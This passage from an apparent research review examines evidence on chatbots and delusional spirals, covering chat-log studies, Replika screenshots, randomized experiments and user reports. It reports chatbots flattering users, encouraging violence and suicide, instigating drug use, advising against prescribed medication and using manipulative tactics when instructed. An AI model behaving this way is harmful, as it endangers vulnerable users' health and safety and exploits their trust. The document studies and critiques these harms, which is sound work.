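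Lawsuits are another source of chat logs, though they usually include only extracts. Wong's *The Chatbot-Delusion Crisis* cites a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT answered 1,460 messages from one manic user in 48 hours, an average of about one every two minutes without allowing for sleep. Other researchers collect screenshots that users have posted in public forums.

These methods all favour conversations that went wrong or that somebody found striking, but researchers can also ask ordinary users for their logs. Active users of Character.AI donated 413,509 messages to the study that measured companionship in three ways (Iyer, 2025, *New Research Sheds Light on AI ‘Companions’*). Nobody has published a comparable collection that includes both users who spiralled into unusual or harmful behaviour and users who did not.

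### Nineteen users who reported harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) examines the logs of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Many came from a support group, and some had already appeared in press reports. Their logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, the longest of which ran to 5,067 messages. Two of the 19 supplied almost half of the messages, so totals for the whole collection depend heavily on them. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o.

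About half of the logs contained pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light, and about half included discussion of whether the AI was sentient. Six involved rituals. For example, one user invented a greeting to check that the chatbot was still the same being, another tried to found a church, and a third began planning a wedding with one of the chatbot's characters. One of the 19 users died by suicide.

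To count what happened in the logs, the researchers wrote 28 codes, which are labels with precise definitions. For example, one code marks messages in which the chatbot claims to have feelings, and another marks those in which the user expresses a wish to harm somebody. There were too many messages to code by hand, so the researchers used a language model. The model received each message with the three before it, quoted any words that fitted the definition and gave a score from 0 to 10, and the researchers counted only high scores.

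The model's labels matched those of human raters on 77.9% of 560 messages. Most of the model's mistakes were false alarms. The majority of raters rejected 116 of the 299 labels it applied, but it missed only eight that the majority would have applied. People found the task hard too, since all three raters agreed on only 74% of the messages.

By this method, more than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. In 37.5% of them, the chatbot told the user that they or their ideas had grand significance. But the researchers also counted messages as sycophantic if they simply restated what the user had said, which a good listener also does. These made up 36.3% of the total. Without the same figures for ordinary users, it is hard to tell how unusual these conversations were.

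### Replies to thoughts of suicide and violence

As an extra check, two of the researchers read every user message that the model had flagged as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged as suicidal, but only 82 of the 133 flagged as violent (61.7%). They used only the confirmed messages to measure how often each kind of response appeared within the next three messages.

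| Chatbot's response | After 69 suicidal messages | After 82 violent messages |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the user's feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged harm (for suicide, this includes referring the user to help) | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or facilitated harm | 9.9% | 33.3% |

A chatbot could respond in more than one of these ways, so the columns do not add up to 100%.

One sentence in the preprint, the version released before formal publication, gives 17% as the figure for encouraging violence. This is almost certainly a mistake, because 16.7% is the figure for discouraging violence. The preprint's chart and the summary that Moore and colleagues published alongside the details of the final paper both give 33.3% for encouragement.

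In one exchange, a user who believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend wrote that he would find a way to kill the people responsible. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first, and said that if he still wanted revenge after that, he should "do it with her beside you". The user introduced the idea of killing, and the chatbot approved of it after adding the idea of resurrection.

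The one-third figure is a share of messages, so it doesn't show that chatbots encourage a third of violent users. It represents fewer than 30 of 82 messages and may largely describe one or two people's conversations, since only two of the 19 users sent five or more violent messages. Three users sent five or more suicidal messages.

The researchers also checked the users' messages by hand, but not all of the chatbots' replies. In the comparison with human raters, most of the raters confirmed only three of the ten replies the model had flagged as encouraging violence, and three of the ten it had flagged as encouraging self-harm. A flag is probably more reliable when the user has just threatened somebody, but the true rate of encouragement could still be well below a third. The model's flags for discouraging violence were equally unreliable, so the chatbots may also have discouraged violence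 less often than the table suggests.

### Who raised the subject

The figures in the table describe what chatbots did after a user voiced a dangerous thought, not how often a chatbot raised one first. Other counts in the study provide a hint about that. The model flagged 106 chatbot messages as encouraging or facilitating self-harm, but only about seven of the 69 suicidal messages received such a reply, so most of the 106 must have come at other points in the conversations.

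If only three in ten of these flags are right, most of the 106 are false alarms, so they may not show that chatbots often encouraged self-harm when the user had not just mentioned it. In the rest, the user may have talked about suicide earlier in the conversation. Reading the 106 messages in context would settle the question and would not take long.

The researchers also wrote a short account of each log, and these accounts differ on who led. In some, the user clearly led. One user gave the chatbot a large amount of text about AI consciousness and superintelligence. Another asked for a message that would preserve the chatbot's personality, then pasted the message into one conversation after another.

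In other cases, the chatbot's contribution was decisive. After the chatbot explained some physics incorrectly, one user came to believe they could see into the future and decided to notify space agencies. Another had doubts about AI sentience and showed the chatbot articles and comments from people they knew. Hearing from other people ought to have offered this user some protection, but the chatbot dismissed the evidence and persuaded them that they were in danger because they had discovered something that others had "worked very hard to suppress".

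Several cases were mixed. In one, a user who was writing a screenplay became attached to a character and asked the chatbot to play the part. The user fell in love after the chatbot wrote love letters. The user had asked for the role-play, but it is unclear from the account who suggested the letters.

According to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI research, the researchers think spirals begin when a person presents an unusual, grandiose, paranoid or imaginary idea. That fits many of the 19 accounts. But a user can present an odd idea without proposing to act on it. If a user offers a theory of time, the chatbot could still be the first to suggest leaving a job to work on it. To find out who introduced a harmful act, researchers therefore need to trace the act separately from the belief behind it.

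### Romance and claims to be conscious

Fifteen of the 19 users expressed romantic interest in their chatbots. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely than usual to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. When a user treated the chatbot as a person, the chatbot was 2.3 times more likely to claim sentience.

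This comparison exaggerates how much the chatbot follows the user's lead, because "usual" here means the average across all 19 logs, including those with little or no romance. Romantic messages cluster in romantic conversations, so one will often follow another regardless of who started. A user's "I love you" may itself be a reply to the chatbot. Across all the logs, the model labelled about 45,000 chatbot messages as romantic, compared with about 25,000 user messages.

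A fairer test would look only at the first romantic message in each user's first romantic conversation. Moore and colleagues have the data for this test but did not report it.

After the user or the chatbot sent a romantic message, the rest of the conversation was also, on average, more than twice as long as it was after other messages at the same relative point. Romantic messages may keep people talking, or people who are enjoying a long conversation may become romantic.

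### Measuring influence in both directions

Mehta and colleagues used nearly the same logs to test whether chatbots and users influenced each other. They classified each message as either endorsing a delusion or not, and found that 15.3% of the users' messages did, compared with 28.6% of the chatbots'. The gap may be partly because chatbots tend to write longer messages, which have more room to endorse a delusion.

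The researchers then built a statistical model to predict each message from those before it. In the model, every delusional message gives a push to later messages, and the push fades with time. For a user's next message, the model has roughly this form:

log-odds of a delusional message = the user's baseline + fading pushes from the user's own earlier messages + fading pushes from the chatbot's earlier messages

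Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, so adding effects on this scale multiplies the odds, much as each agreement from Marta's chatbot multiplied hers. The baseline chance that a typical user's next message will be delusional is about 5% when neither side has recently sent a delusional message. A matching equation predicts the chatbot's messages, which makes four kinds of influence in all.

| Influence | Strength of one push (log-odds) | Turns until it halves | Average effect on the odds |
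|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | About 1.3 times |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | About 1.5 times |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | About 1.5 times |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | About 3 times |

When a user voices a delusion, the chatbot's next reply is much more likely to go along with it, but this effect disappears within a few replies. A chatbot's delusional message has a weaker effect on the user at first, but the effect lasts longer.

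The chatbot's influence on itself is the largest on average because it accumulates. About 76% of a delusional message's effect carries over from one chatbot message to the next, so in a long run of such messages the total effect builds to about four times that of a single message. Only about 22% of the effect of a user's message on the chatbot carries over each turn, so the total never gets much above 1.3 times that of a single message. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel, which keeps turning after the user has set it going.

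To test whether the chatbot influenced the user, the researchers removed that influence from their statistical model and refitted it. If chatbots merely echoed their users, the simpler model should have predicted the users' messages almost as well. Its predictions were worse by a margin far too large to be due to chance.

This counts against the idea that chatbots only repeat what users tell them, but the effect was fairly modest. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 would raise a typical user's chance of a delusional message from about 5% to about 7%. With nearly 400,000 messages, even a small effect will be statistically significant.

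The test also shows prediction, not necessarily cause. It detects what economists call Granger causality, in which one series of events helps to predict another better than the second series' own history does alone. Something outside the log could produce the same pattern. For example, if a user stops sleeping and becomes manic, both the user and the chatbot may write more delusional messages over the following hours, and the chatbot's messages may help to predict the user's even if they do not influence them.

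Errors in the labels could also make the chatbot seem more influential than it was. The labelling software missed about a fifth of the user messages that human raters considered delusional. Suppose it misses a user's first delusional message but catches the chatbot's agreement and the user's next delusional message. The statistical model would then attribute the user's delusion to the chatbot's influence, even though the user voiced it first. The researchers acknowledge that the model treats the labels as error-free.

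Finally, the model does not distinguish one delusion from another, so it treats a user who repeats an old belief the same as one who adopts a new belief from the chatbot. Mehta and colleagues therefore provide useful evidence about what sustains a delusional spiral, but very little about whether the user or the chatbot introduced the beliefs involved.

### Four roles in Replika screenshots

*The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) directly examined who began each harmful exchange. The researchers downloaded six years of posts, ending in March 2023, from the largest Reddit forum for Replika users. Software read the text from screenshots in the posts and used its position to separate the speakers, since Replika's messages appear on the left and the user's on the right. This produced 35,390 excerpts, usually a few exchanges long, from 10,149 users.

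Two researchers read a random sample of 2,000 excerpts to draw up a list of 13 harmful behaviours, and GPT-4o then labelled the remaining excerpts. The researchers found harmful behaviour in 454 of their 2,000 excerpts (22.7%), but the share across the whole collection was 29.3%. GPT-4o probably labelled excerpts as harmful more readily than the researchers did.

The researchers identified four roles that Replika played in these exchanges, based on who started the harmful behaviour and how directly Replika took part. The roles overlap with the four grades of encouragement but do not match them exactly.

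| Role | Who started it | What Replika did | Nearest grade of encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perpetrator | Replika | Did the harm itself, for example by insulting the user | None, since the user is not the one acting |
| Instigator | Replika | Suggested a harmful act or made it seem normal | Proposing or urging |
| Facilitator | User | Helped with the act or joined in | Assisting |
| Enabler | User | Approved, made light of it or failed to object | Agreeing, except where it only failed to object |

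Replika acted as an instigator when it brought beer and cocaine into a role-played scene without the user asking for them. It acted as a facilitator when it told a user who wanted to drink too much that it would be a pleasure to help. It acted as an enabler when it replied "LETS DO IT!!!" to a user who had expressed suicidal thoughts.

In one mundane but telling example, a user asked whether to leave work early, and Replika said yes, "Because you want to spend more time with me!" The user had raised the idea and Replika supplied a reason that suited the relationship, but it is not known whether the user left early.

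Zhang and colleagues show that Replika produced all four kinds of behaviour, so companion chatbots do not always just follow the user's lead. The researchers do not report how often Replika took each role. The largest group of harmful excerpts, 1,931, involved false or misleading information, and 1,678 involved sexual misconduct such as unwanted advances. Another 468 concerned substance abuse and 304 concerned self-harm or suicide. Many of the harms in the collection were therefore things Replika did to users rather than things it encouraged them to do.

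Screenshots also don't reliably show who introduced a harmful idea, because the user decides where the picture begins. Replika may appear to make an unprompted threat when the user has spent ten minutes provoking it. Some users provoked it deliberately in a popular forum challenge, handing Replika a virtual gun or knife to see what it would do and posting the dramatic results. Most of the screenshots date from before today's much more capable models.

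### What a log leaves out

Role-play and sincere belief can look the same in a chat log. Moore and colleagues instructed their labelling model to ignore fiction and jokes, and revised the instructions many times, but the text does not always show whether a user is sincere. A user's beliefs can also change. One of the 19 users began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of one of the characters. Such a change may not be traceable to a single message.

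Even with a complete download, researchers can miss how the user steered the chatbot. ChatGPT stores a conversation as a branching tree, because users can edit an earlier message or ask for a new reply. Moore and colleagues followed a single branch through each tree. If a user rejected four cautious replies and kept a fifth that approved of the plan, the chatbot would appear to have agreed straight away. The researchers also left out hidden material, such as system messages, that can influence the chatbot's replies.

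A log may also begin too late to show where an idea came from. Jaswant Singh Chail had his plan before he joined Replika, but the judge established this from records outside the log. Many users also read forums where other people describe awakening their chatbots, and an idea picked up there may first appear in a chat with no sign of its source.

Chat logs do not record what users do outside the chat. If a user writes that they are going to stop taking a tablet and then changes the subject, the log does not show whether they stopped. Moore and colleagues had no medical records or official diagnoses for most of what their participants described. Interviews can fill some of the gaps. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said they had been through such a spiral, although their accounts depend on memory.

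The study also cannot show how often similar conversations end well, because all 19 people in the Stanford logs reported harm. If a chatbot told a thousand other users that their ideas would change history, and they felt pleased but came to no harm, the same flattery would look far less dangerous. But those users would have had no reason to join a support group.

### Logs that would show who leads

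Researchers could learn much more about whether the user or the chatbot leads by starting from acts instead of messages. For each user, they would list what the person did, such as stopping medication or cutting off contact with a sister, and confirm it through records or relatives. They would then search the whole log for the first mention of that act and note who wrote it. They would also record each time the chatbot agreed with, assisted, proposed or urged the act. The people reading the logs should not know which users came to harm, because readers who know the outcome tend to see warning signs throughout.

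Researchers could get a better measure of who supplied the contents of a delusion by tracing specific details in both directions between user and chatbot, rather than giving each message a yes or no. If the chatbot invents a name for an enemy, or a date on which something must happen, and the user repeats it the next day, the idea almost certainly came from the chatbot. It may mean little if the user only repeats a common word such as "surveillance" after the chatbot has used it.

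Researchers would also need logs from people with similar initial beliefs whose thinking or behaviour did not worsen. If chatbots had encouraged both groups equally, the difference in outcomes would probably come from the users or their circumstances. The logs should include rejected replies, edited messages, saved memories and any instructions the user gave the chatbot.

Whoever mentions a harmful idea first may still not be the more important influence. For example, a user might make one bitter remark about leaving a spouse and forget it, but the chatbot might then bring it up every evening for a month. Mehta and colleagues suggest testing chatbots by replaying real conversations. This could show whether another model would have brought the remark up again, but not what the user would have done next.

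Companies are better placed to find out whether chatbots lead users toward harmful ideas. OpenAI tried the sycophantic version of GPT-4o on some users before releasing it to everyone in April 2025. If it chose those users at random, it could compare what they later wrote with what other users wrote over the same days. If users with the more flattering version wrote more about secret missions or stopping prescribed medication, that would be strong evidence that the chatbot was leading them.

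## Whether a chatbot's words change what people do: evidence from experiments

In a chat log, the effects of a user's worsening illness can look like the effects of the chatbot's replies. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning which replies each person receives.

Suppose 1,000 people are wondering, like Marta, whether to wear only yellow for a year. Researchers toss a coin to assign each person to a chatbot that praises the plan or one that raises doubts. Some people will be sleeping badly and others will already have bought a yellow coat, but random assignment will put roughly equal numbers of each in both groups. If many more people in the praised group are wearing yellow a month later, the chatbot's replies are almost certainly the reason.

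The result is an average, so it doesn't show which participants would have worn yellow anyway. It also depends on the comparison, since praise may appear to have a stronger effect when compared with doubts than when compared with no reply.

No ethics committee would let researchers assign people to a chatbot that encourages suicide or tells them to stop taking epilepsy medication. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) write that inducing real harm in an experiment is indefensible, so they measured minor outcomes instead. The most serious outcomes are also rare. If 1 in 10,000 people came to serious harm in a year and a chatbot doubled that rate, researchers would need about 235,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

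Experiments therefore measure milder things, such as people's stated beliefs and intentions, their choices in laboratory tasks and their behaviour in daily life. Behaviour in daily life is closest to the acts in the lawsuits but also the hardest to observe.

### Feeling right and declining to apologise

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 language models take a user's side. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where voters had judged the writer to be in the wrong. When they took a clear position on a potentially harmful act, such as lying about having sent documents, they endorsed it 47% of the time.

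The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, people imagined being in a dispute and read a single reply written by AI. In the third, people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers randomly assigned people to receive replies that either endorsed their conduct or disapproved of it. Afterwards, people rated how right they felt and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, on scales from 1 to 7.

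| Experiment | Participants | Effect of endorsement on feeling right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with the tone of the reply varied | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with the reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real quarrel | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

All six effects are too large to attribute to chance. They were smallest in the most realistic experiment, where the chatbot's endorsement reduced people's willingness to repair the relationship by about 10%, perhaps because people who had lived through a quarrel could weigh their own memories against the chatbot's opinion.

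Cheng and colleagues compared approving replies with disapproving ones, so they cannot tell how much of the gap in willingness to apologise arose because flattery made people stubborn rather than because criticism made them contrite. They considered neutral replies, but found that people often took these as approval. The results show that the chatbot's opinion affects people's willingness to apologise, but not that flattery makes them less willing than if they had never asked the chatbot.

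A warm, human-like tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Whether they thought the reply came from a person or an AI made no significant difference either, although they trusted the adviser more when they thought it was a person. Endorsement had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as objective, so trust in a chatbot's judgement may matter as much as affection for it. The participants had only just met their adviser, so the experiments tested the effect of a friendly tone, not of a long attachment.

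The researchers also looked at letters that participants had written to the other person in the dispute. In these letters, 75% of participants who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. Writing an apology is closer to making one than choosing a number on a scale is, but the researchers describe this analysis as exploratory. Participants also said they were about 13% more likely to return to the flattering adviser, which would expose them to more flattery.

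### Choices with money at stake

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a chatbot could change people's choices as well as their opinions. They recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India for nine experiments on public policy, investment and health supplements. In each experiment, Google's Gemini 3 Pro argued for one side over at least five exchanges. Some participants talked to a version instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. Others talked to a version with the same goal but no such instructions. A comparison group read cards that favoured one side.

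The chatbot was most persuasive about money. Among people who initially preferred the other investment fund, 35% switched after reading the cards, compared with 62% after talking to the chatbot and 65% after talking to the version told to manipulate. On public policy, the figures were 31%, 46% and 49%. On health, only the version told to manipulate changed more minds than the cards did.

Participants could then act on their final opinion, in some cases by giving up part of a small bonus. The charities, funds and supplements were all invented, as the researchers explained afterwards.

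| Action | After cards | After the chatbot | After the chatbot told to manipulate | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% | Yes |
| Donating to a campaign group | 12% | 15% | 15% | No |
| Staking a bonus on their investment plan | 52% | 60% | 62% | Yes |
| Asking to see a financial adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% | No |
| Spending a bonus on a supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% | No |
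| Asking to see a health adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% | No |

Beliefs changed much more than behaviour, and only two of the six actions became clearly more common. Even those two increases are ambiguous. The petition always matched the participant's own final view, so someone who had resisted the chatbot could sign one too. The increases may also reflect a lively argument making people care more about the subject. However, the cards were persuasive too, so the chatbot might have looked more influential if the comparison group had received no information.

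The health results are not very reassuring. Participants found the chatbot more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects, and the researchers suspect that its safeguards made it dull. The cards, which looked like reviews by other users, were also unusually persuasive. Even if a chatbot cannot persuade people to choose an invented sleeping tablet in one conversation, it might still influence a patient who already dislikes her medicine.

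In the policy conversations, the chatbot used a manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to do so, and in 8.8% without those instructions. Yet both versions changed opinions to a similar extent, and appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less persuasion. Counting manipulative phrases in a chat log is therefore a poor way to estimate how much a chatbot influenced someone.

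None of these conversations involved companionship or romance, which the researchers list as subjects for future work. The goodbye experiment with Jessie involved a companion but measured only how long people stayed.

### Following advice at home

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, with 2,302 people chosen to represent the British population. Most spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group talked to it about their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group.

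People were not much more cautious when more was at stake. Among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed the advice. The rate was also above 60% for advice that the researchers' software classed as high-stakes.

These figures probably overstate the chatbot's influence. They are self-reported, and some participants may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. More importantly, both groups received advice, on different subjects, so nobody knows how many people would have done the same things without it. People were somewhat more likely to follow advice that had surprised them, which suggests that at least some of them had not already planned to do what it advised.

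Another part of the trial offers a cleaner comparison. The researchers randomly gave some versions of the chatbot access to participants' personal details. Among people who used those versions, 77.7% said they had followed the advice, compared with 73.6% of the others. The difference is small, but because both groups discussed the same kinds of problem, it is reasonable evidence that giving a chatbot personal details about someone can affect what they do, or at least what they report doing.

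The trial provides little evidence about dangerous advice, because software checked each reply and replaced any that seemed harmful. Without this check, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful message. People may be more careful with bad advice than with good. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with a poor justification. But a user who already wants to stop a treatment may not ask for much justification.

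People who discussed a problem felt slightly worse straight afterwards than people who discussed a hobby, but two to three weeks later there was no difference. By then, symptoms of depression or anxiety had become noticeably worse for between 6% and 8% of people in each group. The advice was probably not responsible, since the rate was similar whatever people had discussed.

### Four weeks with a friendly chatbot

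Companions are usually warmer than GPT-4o and people use them for longer. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues tested the effects of warmth and longer use with 2,028 British adults. They identified a pattern of activity inside a language model that accompanies relationship-seeking behaviour, such as joking, expressing emotion and claiming to have had experiences. They strengthened or weakened this pattern to make five versions of the chatbot, from cold and formal to very affectionate. Each participant talked to one version about either emotional or political subjects, for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

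People became more attached to the friendlier versions than to the colder ones, though the differences were modest. On a scale from 0 to 100, they were 6 points sadder when conversations ended and 6 points keener to seek AI companionship in future. Their reliance on the chatbot, which included acting on its advice, rose by less than 3 points. A moderately friendly chatbot had the strongest effects, while the most affectionate one put some people off.

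Friendliness also became less appealing over time. In the first session, people found the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Sadness at the end of conversations increased. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the early stages of dependency, when people want something more while liking it less. They classed 23.0% of participants as showing this pattern, and estimated that for every 23 people who used a friendlier version instead of a colder one, one more person would develop it. Among people who also discussed emotional subjects, they estimated one more for every 11.

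"Dependency" may be too strong a word, because the classification is based on the direction in which people's ratings moved, so someone who became slightly sadder and slightly more bored could qualify. The researchers also let participants say goodbye to the chatbot at the end, which took extra time. About 44% did so, but on average people were no more likely to say goodbye to a friendly version than to a cold one.

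The trial found no average effect of friendliness on emotional or social health. The estimate for emotional health was precise, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations either way. A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from the average. The subject of conversation mattered slightly more. People who discussed emotional subjects finished the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than those who discussed politics. Talking about politics may have helped, since those who discussed emotional subjects ended up much like a separate group who had used the chatbot only once.

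*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by MIT and OpenAI, also measured how much people socialised. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to an expressive one, and to discuss personal subjects, impersonal subjects or anything they liked.

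These differences in design had small effects. For example, people who spoke to the expressive voice scored 0.11 lower on emotional dependence than people who typed, on a scale from 1 to 5. Those who discussed personal subjects were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own subjects, but also slightly less dependent. The researchers adjusted these results for how long people spent with the chatbot. This weakens the comparison, because the voices led people to talk for longer.

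The participants who spent the most time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable than the others, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so this part of the study, like a survey, cannot show that longer use caused the differences. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and slightly less sociable over the four weeks, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

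The average participant used the chatbot for 5.3 minutes a day and the heaviest user for about 28. By comparison, Bowen Wan sent ChatGPT more than 1,500 messages a week.

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut and colleagues randomly assigned 992 participants to a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations, one that had a summary of their questionnaire answers, or one that had no personal information. Participants asked it for relationship advice on five consecutive days. How close they felt to the chatbot and how competent they thought it was depended more on repeated use than on whether it knew anything about them. But every group used a chatbot daily, so the study had no comparison group for the effect of repeated use.

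### What a survey of Character.AI users can add

The trials mostly recruited people with no established relationship with a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues instead surveyed existing Character.AI users. Those who gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots reported lower well-being than the rest, by 0.48 in the study's standardised units. The gap was wider among those who used chatbots more intensively and those who disclosed more about themselves.

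However, more intensive use in general was associated with higher well-being. Time spent with a chatbot therefore seems less important than what people use it for. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), another survey of companion users, found no direct link between session length and loneliness.

Neither survey can show whether people felt low before they started using a companion chatbot. In both, people with fewer friends and relatives to turn to used companions more, or were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence that using chatbots for companionship weakened the link between having a small social network and feeling worse, which is mildly discouraging for anyone who hopes a chatbot can replace missing friends.

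The gap in the survey is far larger than any average effect on emotional health consistent with the results of the four-week trial of friendly chatbots. Much of the gap probably reflects the kind of people who seek companionship from chatbots. But the trial compared a friendly chatbot with a cold one, and years with a partner people chose themselves might have effects that a month with an assigned chatbot does not.

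### From paid volunteers to people at risk

There are good reasons to expect larger effects on vulnerable users than on the volunteers in these trials. A person with psychosis may need less persuading, and someone who has confided in a chatbot for months has given it more personal information to use. The researchers also took care to reduce risks. Cheng, Lee and colleagues explain in their 2025 preprint that they chose fairly minor conflicts to avoid distressing people. In a pilot for *Tailored to you*, the chatbot sometimes made conversations more emotionally intense, so Akbulut and colleagues changed its instructions before the main trial. This was right, but it meant that the main trial tested a safer chatbot than the pilot did.

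The experiments could also overstate a chatbot's influence. Many people will sign a petition or move a few dollars between imaginary funds without much thought, but most would hesitate before leaving a spouse. The four-week trial also found that the novelty of a friendly chatbot wears off, so we can't assume that six months of use has six times the effect of one month.

Even a small average increase in distress could noticeably raise the number of people in serious danger. Suppose that distress follows a bell curve and that only people more than three standard deviations above the average are in serious danger, which is about 13.5 in 10,000. If friendly chatbots made everyone more distressed by 0.05 standard deviations, about the largest harm consistent with the four-week trial, that number would rise to 15.9, an 18% increase. Nobody has shown that this happens, and the effect could differ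 from person to person.

In experiments, randomly varying what a chatbot wrote has changed the opinions, intentions and minor choices of thousands of ordinary people. This makes it likely that a chatbot's approval can sway someone who is already wavering. The experiments are much weaker evidence that a chatbot can talk a contented person into a dangerous act. For someone in the middle of a delusional spiral, they show only that influence is possible, not how strong it is.

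### A trial that would narrow the gap

A better trial would recruit people who already use a companion chatbot heavily, including some with a history of psychosis or depression whose doctors agree to take part. It would randomly assign each person to keep the usual product or to use a version that disagreed more readily and took more care with risky plans. Nobody would receive a more dangerous chatbot than the one they already used. The trial would last at least six months, nearly as long as Adam Raine talked to ChatGPT.

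The researchers would decide in advance which behaviours to measure, and would use records where possible. With participants' consent, they could check whether people collected their prescriptions, how much they slept, how often they contacted friends and relatives, and whether they made large or unusual payments. Clinicians would interview participants every month or two without knowing which version each had used.

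Such outcomes are common enough to study. If 10% of participants using the usual product stopped collecting a prescribed medicine against medical advice, and the safer version reduced this to 7%, a trial with about 1,350 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The total, about 2,700 people, is smaller than the number Akbulut and colleagues recruited for their experiments on manipulation.

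The same trial could measure influence directly by having the chatbot suggest harmless acts. It might suggest calling a relative on Sunday to a randomly chosen half of the participants, and taking a long walk to the other half. Researchers could then use phone records and step counts to compare how many people did each thing with and without the suggestion, a comparison missing from the advice trial. If people with psychosis, or those most attached to their companion, acted on the suggestions far more often than others, researchers could estimate how much more easily a chatbot can influence them.

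An independent safety board would need to monitor the results and stop the trial if one group fared clearly worse. Researchers would also have to step in when a participant seemed to be in danger, which would prevent some of the harm they were trying to measure. The trial would therefore underestimate the risk to people who use these products without supervision.

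## What user reports can and cannot show

Most of what researchers know so far about severe cases comes from people who describe what happened to them or to someone close to them. A good report can show that a particular failure has occurred, but not how common it is, and it rarely establishes what caused the harm.

### How accounts reach researchers

The Human Line Project began as a handful of people talking on Reddit, among them Allan Brooks, who had believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. In January its support group had around 200 members, according to Michigan Public (2026). Some were recovering from their own spirals and others were relatives or friends. The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* reports about 400 members. The project also collects accounts through a form on its website.

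Many people post their stories on forums. Futurism describes a developer whose search for such accounts returned hundreds of pages, posts and manifestos. App reviews are also public, but they favour satisfied customers, and someone who believes that a chatbot has chosen them for a mission is unlikely to rate it poorly.

Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* is based on 93 complaints about ChatGPT made over a year to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency. Some were about subscriptions that were hard to cancel. In another, a mother in Utah wrote that her son was having a delusional breakdown and that ChatGPT was advising him not to take his prescribed medication. Gizmodo could not verify the complaints because the FTC had removed identifying details. One describes itself as "admissible testimony from within the system itself", which suggests that ChatGPT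 wrote at least part of it. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* counts about 200 complaints against AI companies in an FTC database, on subjects that include deceptive practices and poor service.

Journalists have made a few cases famous. Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026), in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, found 71 news articles about 36 cases, all published between September 2025 and January 2026.

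Clinical case reports are usually better documented, because a doctor can examine the patient, order blood tests and question the family. But lists of them can mislead. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) describes itself as covering 35 reported instances, but some of its numbered cases are opinion articles, and one is the whole press review by Chung and colleagues. Another matches the widely reported case of Stein-Erik Soelberg. Anyone who adds up such lists will count some people more than once.

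### The Human Line Project's 185 reports

Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed answers that people submitted through the project's form between August 2025 and February 2026. After discarding blank, duplicate and very thin responses, they had 185 reports: 95 first-hand and 90 second-hand, the latter mostly from close relatives and partners. Two raters with clinical experience read each report and marked whether it mentioned features such as delusions or job loss. Morrin settled their disagreements.

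The raters found delusions in 102 of the 185 reports (55.1%). The most common theme was a belief that the AI was conscious, which appeared in 47. Fifty of the 102 also described the chatbot validating the person's beliefs. Only three of the 185 reports described a chatbot challenging a belief, although people who came to report harm may not have thought to mention this.

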